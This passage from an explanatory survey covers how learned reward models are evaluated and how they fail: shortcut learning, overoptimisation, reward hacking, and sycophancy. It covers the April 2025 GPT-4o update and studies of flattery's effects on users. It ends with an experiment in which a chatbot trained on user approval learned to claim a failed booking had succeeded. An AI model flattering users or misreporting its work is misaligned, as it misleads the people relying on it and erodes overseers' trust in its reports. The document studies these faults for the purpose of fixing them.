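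The corridor also shows how mistakes in the labels can hide the problem. With the coin in the middle square, the two rules pick different winners in half of the pairs that are not ties. Suppose 5% of the comparisons come from such corridors and raters choose the wrong clip 10% of the time. Leaving ties aside, the correct rule matches 90% of the labels and the wrong one 88%, a difference that a test with a few hundred comparisons could easily miss. On the pairs where the rules disagree, the correct rule matches 90% of the labels and the wrong one 10%. Developers should therefore list rival explanations of the labels and test the model on cases where those explanations give different answers.

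Researchers can also look inside the model. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affect the score. They found that learned rewards often relied on incidental features of the environment. But the maps also often highlighted changes in the score that made no difference to the task, so the maps are better for suggesting a rival explanation than for confirming it.

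The most direct repair is to vary whatever stayed the same during training. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues did this by inventing episodes, and their agents then avoided a trap that the real training data hardly covered. For text, the equivalent is to break the link between style and quality, for instance by adding more pairs in which a generally weaker chatbot gave the better answer. Community Alignment goes further by using one chatbot for every answer, so the reward model cannot learn to favour one chatbot over another, although it still learned to favour longer answers.

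Other kinds of feedback can rule out explanations that comparisons leave open. A rater in the corridor could say "I want it to reach the coin", and a robot's user can say that two distances from a cold stove are equally good. One such answer may be more informative than hundreds of comparisons for which both explanations predict the same choice. This works best when people can name the few things that might matter, as they can in a kitchen. Nobody can list all the rival explanations for what makes writing good, so people will discover some confusion only when they judge the policy's new behaviour.

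### From symptom to repair

A reward model can have several of these faults at once. Developers should start with checks that need no retraining, such as separating the results by length, paraphrasing answers and reversing the context. Calibrated features and GIFT have been tested most narrowly, because their developers used only tasks they designed themselves. The results for DynaCF and training on contexts include other groups' benchmarks, but they only measure how well the models rank existing answers, so they do not show how a policy trained on the repaired model would behave.

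| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair | Evidence for the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is much lower when the shorter, plainer or refusing answer is better | Shortcut | Give less weight to pairs whose scores change with surface edits | Liu and colleagues: three public benchmarks |
| Accuracy drops when a whole chatbot or user group is new | Shortcut, or real differences between people | Collect more varied answers and raters; repeat questions to tell the two apart | Verhoeven and colleagues recommend the test but did not try a repair |
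| Rankings reverse when answers are paraphrased | Score depends on particular words | Replace an implicit reward model with an explicit one | Razin and colleagues: their own paraphrase test and public datasets |
| Ranking stays the same when the context should reverse it | Missing or ignored context | Record the context and train on pairs whose preference it reverses | Pitis and colleagues: their own data, and other groups' data, some with added contexts |
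| A robot treats a feature as equally important in every situation | Missing or ignored context | Ask about one feature at a time and learn how context changes it | Forsey-Smerek and colleagues: only their own simulated tasks and a study with 12 people |
| Scores become arbitrary when new objects appear | Reward tied to the training objects | Infer the intention and match new objects to familiar ones | Amin and colleagues: only their own simulated and physical tasks |
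| Predictions are poor for a new user | Unknown personal preferences | Infer them from a few choices and response times | Sun and colleagues: a proof, synthetic data and records of human decisions |
| Held-out accuracy is high, but the policy fails when the layout changes | Several rewards fit the data | Vary the environment and add other kinds of feedback | Reddy and colleagues: their own choice of simulated tasks, with programs as raters |

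## Comparing the learned reward with its alternatives

A reward model can pass all these checks and still be no better than something simpler. Developers can write a reward by hand, such as a penalty whenever a robot comes within 0.6 metres of a person. They can skip the reward and train the policy to imitate good examples. They can also ask a general language model to grade behaviour, usually against a rubric. The comparison should also include a trivial score, such as the length of an answer. Length would be a poor reward to train a policy on, but if it predicts judgments as well as the reward model does, the model's labels were not worth their cost.

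The table lists the available tests, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with held-out labels | Whether the model predicts judgments better than its rivals | Whether a policy trained on it will behave well |
| Accuracy and spread of scores on the policy's own answers | Whether training will get a clear and correct signal at the start | What happens once the policy has changed |
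| Check of named sub-scores | Whether a score called "safety" follows safety | Whether the total weighs the qualities as people do |
| Distance from a known reward | Whether a learning method can recover a reward | Anything about a target that has no known reward |
| Choosing the best of many answers | Whether strong selection finds the model's errors | Errors on behaviour the current policy never produces |
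| Training a new policy from scratch | Whether the reward can teach the task by itself | Whether people like the result |
| New human judgments of the trained behaviour | Whether people approve of it | Whether they will still approve later |

### Agreement with held-out labels

The easiest comparison is to score the same held-out pairs with the reward model and each alternative, then count how often each one picks the recorded winner. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) included a scorer that rates answers only by length. In one of the paper's tests, four language models each answered each prompt 32 times. The prompts came from five standard benchmarks, and automatic checks determined which answers were correct. Each scorer then chose between a correct and an incorrect answer to the same prompt. The table gives some of the results.

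| Scorer | Mathematics | Coding | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B, a trained reward model | 79% | 68% | 69% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, a trained reward model | 68% | 74% | 64% |
| ArmoRM, a trained reward model | 71% | 54% | 61% |
| Claude 3.5 with the Arena-Hard grading prompt | 86% | 54% | 68% |
| Claude 3.5 with the Alpaca grading prompt | 63% | 52% | 59% |
| Length only | 50% | 31% | 46% |

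On average, the length scorer did slightly worse than guessing, so the better reward models had clearly learned something other than length. But if it gives longer answers higher scores, as its name (NaiveVerbosityModel) suggests, always picking the shorter answer would be right about 69% of the time on coding. Only one of the 15 other scorers did better there. Developers should test trivial rules like this in both directions, because either can do well.

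These tasks have correct answers. When the target is undefined, length is probably a harder baseline to beat, because many raters do prefer longer answers. The reward model in the earlier example is 72% accurate on data where the longer answer wins two-thirds of the time, so it is only five points better than always choosing the longer answer. Its accuracy on pairs of similar length is a better measure of what it has learned from the labels.

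### Language models as graders

General language models can grade answers without training on a developer's own comparisons. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared them with trained reward models on 1,865 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. For most prompts, the scorer has to pick the one good answer among four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy.

A trained reward model with only eight billion parameters scored highest, at 84.1%, ahead of two general models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5%) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5%). It was far better than Gemini at rejecting answers that missed the point of the question (98.4% against 80.5%), but worse at mathematics (77.6% against 89.8%). The general models date from 2025, so the order may have changed since.

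Malik and colleagues considered preference labels subjective, so they deliberately avoided questions of taste and chose tasks where they could defend one answer as right, such as obeying an instruction to write without the letter "u". They also kept the safety questions conservative where users might disagree. A high score therefore shows that a reward model detects errors, which good writing also requires, but it shows little about how the model chooses between two competent condolence letters.

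One part of the benchmark comes closer to that problem by using questions with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and it gets further credit if the gap between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the right answers. Suppose it gives "red" 3.0, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 1.0. The gap is 1.5 and the spread is 0.5, so the model earns the further credit. If "brown" scored 2.2, the ranking would still be correct, but training would reward the move from "green" to "red" more than the move from "brown" to "green". Developers could build similar sets for an undefined target from answers that raters consistently call equally good.

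### The case for rubrics, and the problem of wording

With a rubric, developers can tell a grader what to look for. They can change a criterion without collecting new labels, and they can see which criterion lowered a score.

The main objection to a rubric is that it moves the vagueness of the target into its own wording. If a rubric for a robot that moves around people includes "keeps a respectful distance", the grader still has to decide what is respectful. Anyone can check "stays at least 1.2 metres away", but that is a hand-written metric, and the robot will fail it in every narrow corridor. Most rubrics fall between the two, and the grader fills in whatever they leave out.

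In experiments by Frick and colleagues, rewording the grading prompt raised Claude 3.5's average accuracy from 59% to 68%, and its accuracy on mathematics from 63% to 86%. The average accuracy of two other language models changed by four and seven points. The researchers could tell which prompt was better because they had fixed correct answers to compare against. When the target is undefined, developers need human judgments to choose a prompt, so a rubric reduces the need for human labels but doesn't eliminate it.

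*Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sorts the mistakes of rubric-based graders by cause and includes a category for mistakes that the rubric did not cause. This distinction is useful because rewriting the criteria won't help a grader that misread the answer. The project tests its graders on *RewardBench 2*, leaving out the questions with several good answers because the graders must pick a single winner. It uses 100 cases from each remaining subject to develop written guidance for the graders, then tests the graders on the other 1,263. Because the development and test cases cover the same subjects, this is closer to a random split than to a test of transfer.

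There is less evidence on undefined targets, and it is less favourable. In the main example, the legal experiment, lawyers' comparisons were far more informative than their rubric scores. But a language model may apply a long list of criteria more thoroughly than the lawyers did.

Developers can roughly estimate how much a rubric's wording matters by having two people independently write rubrics for the same purpose. If the rubrics pick different winners on 20% of pairs, one of them must disagree with the human label on each of those pairs, so their average accuracy can't exceed 90%. Checking both against a few hundred human choices then shows which is more accurate, and whether a reward model fitted to similar choices would beat them.

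### Accuracy and the quality of the trained policy

Developers usually want a reward model to train a policy, and a more accurate reward model doesn't guarantee a better policy. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and put the language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. They report that among the top reward models, those with higher scores on the original *RewardBench* (2024) tended to produce worse language models. Once most leading reward models do well on that benchmark, the remaining differences between their scores may have little to do with how useful they are for training.

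Malik and colleagues found that scores on their newer benchmark correlate strongly with results when developers use the reward model to pick the best of several answers. For PPO training, they describe the benchmark only as a helpful signal. The policy could get worse if the reward model came from a different lineage of language models than the policy. A developer who downloads the top-ranked reward model may therefore end up with a poor policy.

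*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers part of an explanation. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on how much higher. Reward variance measures this spread as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt.

Suppose a policy produces two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the answers correctly, but the reward variance is 0.25 for the first model and 0.0001 for the second. When the scores are nearly equal, training changes the policy slowly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound, proportional to variance^(−1/3), on the time needed to raise the reward by a given amount. The second model's variance is 2,500 times smaller, so its lower bound is about 14 times larger. Multiplying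 all of a model's scores by ten would raise the variance without making the model any better at distinguishing the answers, so they put the reward models on the same scale before comparing them.

The test used a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. ArmoRM served as the true reward and labelled all the training pairs. Some reward models were trained mostly on pairs of the policy's own answers, others on various chatbots' answers from a public dataset. Another was built to rank every pair correctly but keep the scores close together.

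| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| Trained half on each | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| Trained only on the dataset's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, scores close together | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| ArmoRM itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

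The policy improved much more slowly when trained on the reward model with perfect ranking and low variance than on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the less accurate models even raised the policy's ArmoRM score faster than training on ArmoRM directly.

After one pass, reward variance correlated with the policy's improvement at 0.83, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. Accuracy alone correlated negatively, but this result comes from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so it doesn't mean that accuracy does harm. In a second experiment, with four public reward models, the score from the highest-variance model rose the most, but that model was inaccurate and the policy did not improve to match.

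The difference between the two accuracy columns is the most useful result for developers. On the dataset's answers, the reward model in the third row is more accurate than the one in the first, by 76.2% to 63.0%. Yet Razin and colleagues found that models with high accuracy on the dataset and low accuracy on the policy's own answers worked poorly for training the policy. Developers should therefore sample pairs of answers from the policy they are about to train, have people label them, and check both the reward model's accuracy and the spread of its scores. They should repeat this for each new policy, because a reward model that separates one policy's answers well may give nearly equal scores to another's.

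These experiments used ArmoRM in place of human judges. It is a rough substitute for careful human judgment, since it picked the correct answer in only 61% of the pairs in the test by Frick and colleagues. The experiments show how well training a policy on one reward model raises its score from another. The result about variance doesn't depend on ArmoRM being right, but how much accuracy developers can safely give up for faster training might.

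### Named sub-scores and known rewards

Some reward models, including ArmoRM, combine several scores with names such as "helpfulness" and "safety", so that developers can see why an answer did well. The total can predict preferences accurately even if the names are misleading. To check a name, developers need pairs of answers that people rated differently on that quality and about equally on all the others. The score with that name should predict the difference better than the other scores do. If the "safety" score predicts which answer is more helpful just as accurately as the "helpfulness" score does, the two names don't identify separate qualities.

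Ordinary preference data cannot settle the comparison between a learned reward and its alternatives, because a better answer is usually better in several ways at once. If raters mostly chose the clearer answer, an accurate safety score can look useless. Clear answers also tend to be correct, so a readability score can look excellent.

Where researchers know the true reward, as in many simulated tasks, they can compare the learned reward with it directly. Subtracting one from the other would be misleading, because two rewards can favour the same behaviour even if they differ in scale, or if one adds a bonus for entering a promising state and an equal penalty for leaving it. A measure called EPIC removes these differences and then converts the correlation ρ between the two rewards into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

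Measuring the distance between the learned reward and the true reward doesn't require training a new policy, so comparing learning methods this way takes little compute. It can't be used directly for good writing or considerate movement, because there is no true reward to compare with. Even in a simulation, a small average distance can hide one situation that the learned reward badly overrates, and a policy may learn to reach exactly that situation.

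### Training a new policy from scratch

Researchers usually train the policy and the reward model together, then judge the reward model by how well that policy behaves. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* that this test is too lenient. They freeze the finished reward model and check whether it can teach the task to a new, untrained policy. A reward model that fails this check has helped produce one policy, but researchers can't use it to train a different kind of robot or try a better learning algorithm.

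The first experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a program that knew the true reward in place of a human rater. The number of comparisons was fixed, but the original policy practised for different lengths of time between rounds, for a total of one million to eight million steps. With more practice, the original policy got better, but new policies trained on the resulting reward model got worse. Choosing a reward model by the original policy's performance alone would therefore have meant picking the worst one for reuse.

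The range of behavior in the comparisons may explain this. With eight million steps, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with one million they ranged from poor to good. A new policy starts by moving at random, and a reward model trained almost entirely on good running learns little about such clumsy movement. This is McKinney and colleagues' hypothesis, and they did not see a significant effect of the same kind in a simpler task.

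The simpler task had two rooms joined by a doorway, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original policies rarely left it, so the reward model had few examples from the outer room and sometimes mistakenly gave a square there a very high score. Some new policies went straight to that square and earned almost no true reward. When the researchers averaged five reward models, each fitted to a different random sample of the comparisons, every new policy did at least as well as the original. Averaging lowered the mistaken high scores because the five models made different errors. The benefit appeared only after retraining, since the original policies performed about the same with one reward model or five.

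Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, included retraining in a comparison of hand-written rewards, learned rewards and a combination of the two. The combination keeps the hand-written reward and learns a correction:

repaired reward = hand-written reward + g

In each round, the program trains a policy on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, which can be mediocre. It then adjusts the correction g to fit the preferences. Suppose the hand-written reward gives episode A 10 points and episode B 6, but the rater prefers B. The program could fix this by raising B's score or lowering A's. Its loss discourages changes to the preferred episode's score, so it tends to lower A's. This helps correct a common fault in hand-written rewards, which is giving too much credit to something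 the designer didn't foresee. The loss also discourages changes where the hand-written reward already agreed with the rater.

In one of the four test tasks, the faulty hand-written reward for a group of self-driving cars was the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block a motorway entrance so that slower vehicles couldn't join. The other tasks were pandemic restrictions, insulin doses and watering tomatoes in a small grid. After the first round of preferences, none of the alternatives, including rewards learned from preferences alone, significantly outperformed the repaired reward in any task. In three of the four tasks, the repaired reward was significantly better than every alternative in at least one round.

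New policies trained on the repaired reward from different random starting points also did well. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained policies for longer than they had when collecting the preferences. Performance stayed steady or improved in the traffic and pandemic tasks, but eventually got worse in the insulin task.

Programs with access to the true reward supplied all the preferences, and each result averages only three runs. Still, the comparison suggests that developers can combine a hand-written reward with a learned one for embodied tasks. People can easily specify parts of considerate movement, such as reaching the goal and not hitting anyone, and the model can learn the rest from preference comparisons. It is less clear what part of the reward people could write by hand for a poem.

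### Overoptimisation

The decline in the insulin task is an example of overoptimisation, in which training continues to raise the reward model's score while the behaviour gets worse. Reward models overrate some behaviours and underrate others, and training a policy to score highly favours the overrated ones.

An invented example shows why a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it chooses answers. Suppose the quality of 99% of a chatbot's answers is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the reward model scores these answers perfectly. The other 1% have a quality of 0 but use a trick that earns the highest possible score. In a random pair, the model makes a mistake only when exactly one answer uses the trick, so its accuracy is about 98%. But when it chooses the best of several answers, it picks one that uses the trick whenever there is one among them.

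| Number of answers | Chance of choosing a trick answer | Average quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.77 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.82 |
| 32 | 28% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 63% | 0.36 |

Quality rises at first because there are more good answers to choose from. Beyond about ten answers it falls, because at least one of them is increasingly likely to use the trick. The average score rises throughout. Reinforcement learning can lead to more use of the trick than choosing from 100 answers does, since it makes the trick more frequent each time the trick succeeds.

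Frick and colleagues looked for this pattern in real reward models by having each one choose from up to 32 answers and plotting how often its choice was correct. On the coding benchmark, many reward models chose worse answers as the number of options grew. Citing Gao and colleagues (2022), they note that choosing the best of 32 changes the distribution of answers about as much as PPO training does. The test can therefore preview problems that might arise in training with little compute, but it can reveal only tricks that the current policy already uses occasionally.

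When the target is undefined, people have to replace the automatic check. Developers can have the reward model choose the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 answers to the same prompts, then ask raters to compare the choices. If raters stop preferring the answers chosen from larger sets while the reward model's score keeps rising, further training on this reward model will probably do harm.

Training produced similar results. In the experiments by Razin and colleagues, ArmoRM's score stopped improving sooner when the policy trained on an imperfect reward model, and could fall with enough training. McKinney and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic finding that a reward model became worse at predicting which of two answers people preferred as its scores for them rose. Training moves the policy towards high-scoring answers, so the reward model becomes least reliable on the answers the policy gives most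 often.

Developers can stop training early, penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, or collect new judgments on its latest behaviour. The first two limit both the damage from errors in the reward model and the improvement. New judgments can correct those errors, and they are the only way to find out whether people like the result.

### How people judged the Playhouse agents

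*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* remains one of the most complete comparisons of this kind. The DeepMind team worked in the Playhouse, its simulated 3D house, and fitted the reward model to the moments of progress and regress that raters had marked. The team used three kinds of test to compare agents that only imitated people, agents that also learned from this reward model, and agents that also learned from scripted rewards.

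The scripted tests took the least effort to run. A program gave instructions in a fixed form, such as "Put object X next to Y", and checked the result. On that task, agents trained only by imitation stopped improving after about 700,000 training updates. Adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate, although the agents never received the scripted reward for the task. Agents trained with the learned reward beat the imitation agents on all six scripted tasks.

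The second test used the 162 scenarios on which agents trained on scripted rewards did poorly, even though they did well on the scripted tasks. The scenarios came from sessions in which the team asked people to give the agent difficult instructions. Each agent continued every scenario ten times, and people marked each of its 1,620 recordings as a success or a failure. Agents trained on the learned reward succeeded more often than even an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters, and they finished sooner.

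The paper describes the scripted-reward agents as struggling when they interact with people, but the evidence comes from these recorded scenarios, not live sessions. The comparison is also between six scripts and a reward model trained on more than 360,000 varied episodes. It shows that scripts for six tasks poorly represented the range of things people ask for, and that this wasn't apparent from results on those tasks. This doesn't mean that a programmer would write a bad reward for lifting an object.

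In the last test, people interacted live with an agent for five minutes, giving it an average of 3.5 instructions or questions per session, and then reported whether it had succeeded. The agent with the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time, significantly more often than the imitation agent. The paper reports this as 93% of the human level in some places and 92% in others, which implies that people in the agent's role succeeded about 96% of the time.

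Live sessions are closest to real use, but they can miss differences between agents. The team also trained agents with simulated instruction-givers and compared them with agents trained on replayed human instructions. Both kinds of agent did equally well in live sessions and on a set of easier scenarios, but on the 162 difficult scenarios, those trained with simulated instructions did significantly worse. People in live sessions presumably gave many instructions that both kinds could follow. Developers therefore need to test agents on a fixed set of hard cases as well as in live sessions.

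In these experiments, the agents started from an imitation policy and kept imitating people while they learned from the reward, so the results show what the reward adds to imitation. It helped more with movement than with answering questions. The reward model's score rose steadily during training, on both new and old episodes, but an overoptimised policy could produce the same curve, so the team needed the human verdicts to rule that out.

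In a further experiment, the team repeated the whole cycle for one task, building towers. It collected and annotated 55,000 episodes, trained an agent on them, then did the same with 66,000 episodes of the new agent's behaviour. Each round produced a better agent, and the second agent scored higher than people on scenarios for this task. This is good evidence that new judgments can keep a reward model useful as the policy changes. The team needed 121,000 annotated episodes for this one task, which gives an idea of the annotation effort involved.

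### A learned comfort score for robots

*SocNavGym* (Kapoor, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) compares a learned and a hand-written reward for a robot moving around people in a flat simulated room. Both rewards give +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and a small amount for getting closer to the goal. They differ in how they penalise discomfort. The hand-written penalty starts when the robot comes within 0.6 metres of someone and grows steadily as it gets closer. The learned penalty uses a neural network, fitted to people's opinions, that scores the situation from 0 (extreme disturbance) to 1 (no disturbance). The penalty is proportional to the score minus 1. The network can take into account whether the robot is moving towards someone or about to pass between two people who are talking.

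The researchers trained an agent on each reward in three settings and tested each agent in 100 episodes. The first setting was a room with one person. The second had seven people, some of them in groups. In the third, groups could also form and break up during an episode.

| Result | One person, hand-written | One person, learned | Seven people, hand-written | Seven people, learned | Changing groups, hand-written | Changing groups, learned |
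|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 9 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Episodes with a collision with a person | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes that ran out of time | 10 | 26 | 50 | 8 | 53 | 4 |
| Discomfort by the learned score | 5.5 | 2.4 | 17.8 | 4.6 | 22.4 | 5.4 |
| Discomfort by the hand-written rule | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.34 |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the learned reward leads to better social behaviour. The fourfold reduction in discomfort in the crowded rooms is the most striking evidence but also the weakest, because discomfort is measured with the same score that one of the agents trained on. The last row is a fairer comparison because it uses the hand-written rule, which the agents with the learned reward had not trained on, and they still caused less discomfort.

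The discomfort figures appear to be totals for a whole episode, so an agent that wanders for longer collects more. Dividing them by the average time to the goal shrinks the advantage, as measured by the learned score, from about 4.1 times to 1.7 in the room with changing groups, and from 3.8 to 2.2 in the other crowded room.

The collisions also complicate the conclusion. In the second setting, the agent with the learned reward hit a person in six episodes, while the agent with the hand-written reward never did. This may be partly because the second agent failed to arrive in half of its episodes, and a robot that hangs back is less likely to hit anyone. Still, most people would mind a collision more than a slow robot, and the average discomfort score does not show this.

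The hand-written reward may also have had a disadvantage unrelated to comfort. Within 0.6 metres of someone, its formula replaces the reward for progress with the penalty, while the learned version always adds the two. The agent using the hand-written reward therefore earned nothing for moving towards its goal through a crowd, which might explain why it so often ran out of time. A fairer test would give both agents the progress reward everywhere and change only the comfort term.

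All these results come from the simulator, and nobody asked people to judge how the trained agents moved. Such a test would be easy to add because the simulator, unlike a real building, can start both agents in the same room with the same people. Raters could watch the two recordings side by side and choose the more considerate robot. The raters should not be the people whose opinions trained the comfort score, and some should see the scene from the position of someone the robot passes, because a path that looks smooth from above may feel uncomfortable at close range.

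## Checking momentary approval against later judgment

New human judgments show whether people approve of a policy's behaviour at the time, but people may judge it differently after living with the consequences. Fitting the reward model more closely to the judgments it learned from cannot correct this difference, because the model already predicts those judgments.

In an invented example, 100 people have each written a speech for a friend's wedding and ask a chatbot whether it is ready. Answer A calls the speech warm and funny and tells them to change nothing. Answer B warns that a joke about the groom's former girlfriend will embarrass the couple. Seventy people prefer A. All 100 follow A's advice, and the joke falls flat. When they see both answers again the next day, only 20 still prefer A.

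Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first set of labels gives A a lead of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The second set puts A behind by 1.39. A reward model that learned the 0.85 lead exactly would match 70% of the momentary labels and 20% of the considered ones. No model that gives everyone the same answer can match more than 70% of the momentary labels. Collecting more labels before the wedding would only make the 0.85 estimate more precise.

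The usual checks would not find this fault. People who answered twice before the wedding would mostly give the same answer, so rater error would look low. The praise is the reason these people prefer A, so a reward model that favours it isn't relying on a shortcut. Unlike in overoptimisation, the policy doesn't need to exploit any error in the reward model's predictions.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

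Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them too much. The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered people and also encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the weight given to each affects how the model behaves. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and added fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

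As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs signal 0.2, the candid answer leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. Changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 makes training favour the flattering answer by 0.2 points, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

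OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and says that each change may have contributed and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It found cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, but no evidence of a broad effect. It does not describe a version trained without the thumbs signal, which would have directly tested the signal's effect. The case is consistent with the idea that momentary approval produces flattery, but it cannot show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data.

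Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, and its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, generally looked good. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

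The A/B test could not serve as an independent check because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Suppose a user's approval is the sum of the value they will later see in the answer and the pleasure it gives them now. If an update raises the pleasure by 0.5 and lowers the later value by 0.2, approval rises by 0.3. An A/B test on new users will also find a gain of about 0.3, and a larger test will only measure that gain more precisely. The test can reveal that real users dislike a policy that scored well on a reward model, but it can't reveal that they will later value the answers less.

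OpenAI's A/B tests also record which of two answers people prefer and how much they use the product. The preferences are momentary judgments too. Usage could reveal disappointment, but only if disappointed people stop coming back while the test is running. The expert testers were few and their complaint was vague, but they were judging the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour, so their view was more independent of the training signal than the much larger body of user data.

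### What flattery does to a user's judgment

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured how often chatbots take the user's side and how this affects people. The researchers first tested 11 models on three sets of prompts. One set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models endorsed their actions in 51% of cases on average. The models also endorsed 47% of statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature.

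The paper's headline result is that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The 49% seems to mean percentage points, since 49 is the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). A relative increase is undefined for the Reddit posts, where the human rate was zero by design.

The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined being in one of four conflicts and read a response that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how the group that received flattering responses differed from the other group, on scales from 1 to 7.

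| Measure | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 (62%) | +1.53 (43%) | +1.04 (25%) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28%) | −1.03 (21%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery. Whether the response's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends, and neither did telling them that the response came from an AI.

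People nevertheless preferred the flattering responses. They rated these responses 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and in the first and third experiments were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Participants often called the flattering models "objective" or "fair". In its account of the study, Stanford (2026) suggests that people missed the flattery because the models rarely told users they were right and instead used neutral, academic-sounding language. Developers who only tell raters to mark flattery down may therefore see little improvement, because raters have to notice it first.

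The experiments measured intentions immediately after the response, so they do not show that anyone later regretted preferring flattery. They also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral responses as approval, so part of the difference may come from disapproval. In the live chats, the less flattering model expressed disapproval of the user's behaviour, but no one could check who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The study is strong evidence that momentary preference can reward a response that makes people less willing to examine their own conduct, but weaker evidence about what those people would want on reflection.

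### How developers have responded

OpenAI's first explanation of the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was blunter than its second. In it, the company says it "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promises to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The second, longer account adds that OpenAI will include sycophancy tests in its release process and will block a release over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

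OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) reported that the company had changed how it uses feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The post does not describe those measures, but it says that OpenAI looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery makes people more willing to return, so return visits can have the same bias as a thumbs-up, even though they happen later.

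*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in Anthropic's own data. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used an automated tool to look for conversations with Claude that might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. The most common type of severe case appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 of 1.5 million conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average. A reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes preferred the answer with more potential to distort. The researchers see this as a possible weakness of training on short-term preferences, but add that people may truly want to defer to an assistant.

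Candour can also lose a developer some goodwill. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* reports a remark by Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft manager, that developers deliberately trained sycophantic behaviour after users reacted badly to honest assessments of their personalities. This is one person's account, reported secondhand, but it describes how a model could come to flatter users without any technical mistake.

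### Experiments that train on momentary approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues directly tested the effect of training on approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), using simulated users. Neither the GPT-4o case nor the survey of 11 models isolates that effect. In each round, language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings without a separate reward model. In one task, the chatbot had to book a ticket with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and disliked hearing about it, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

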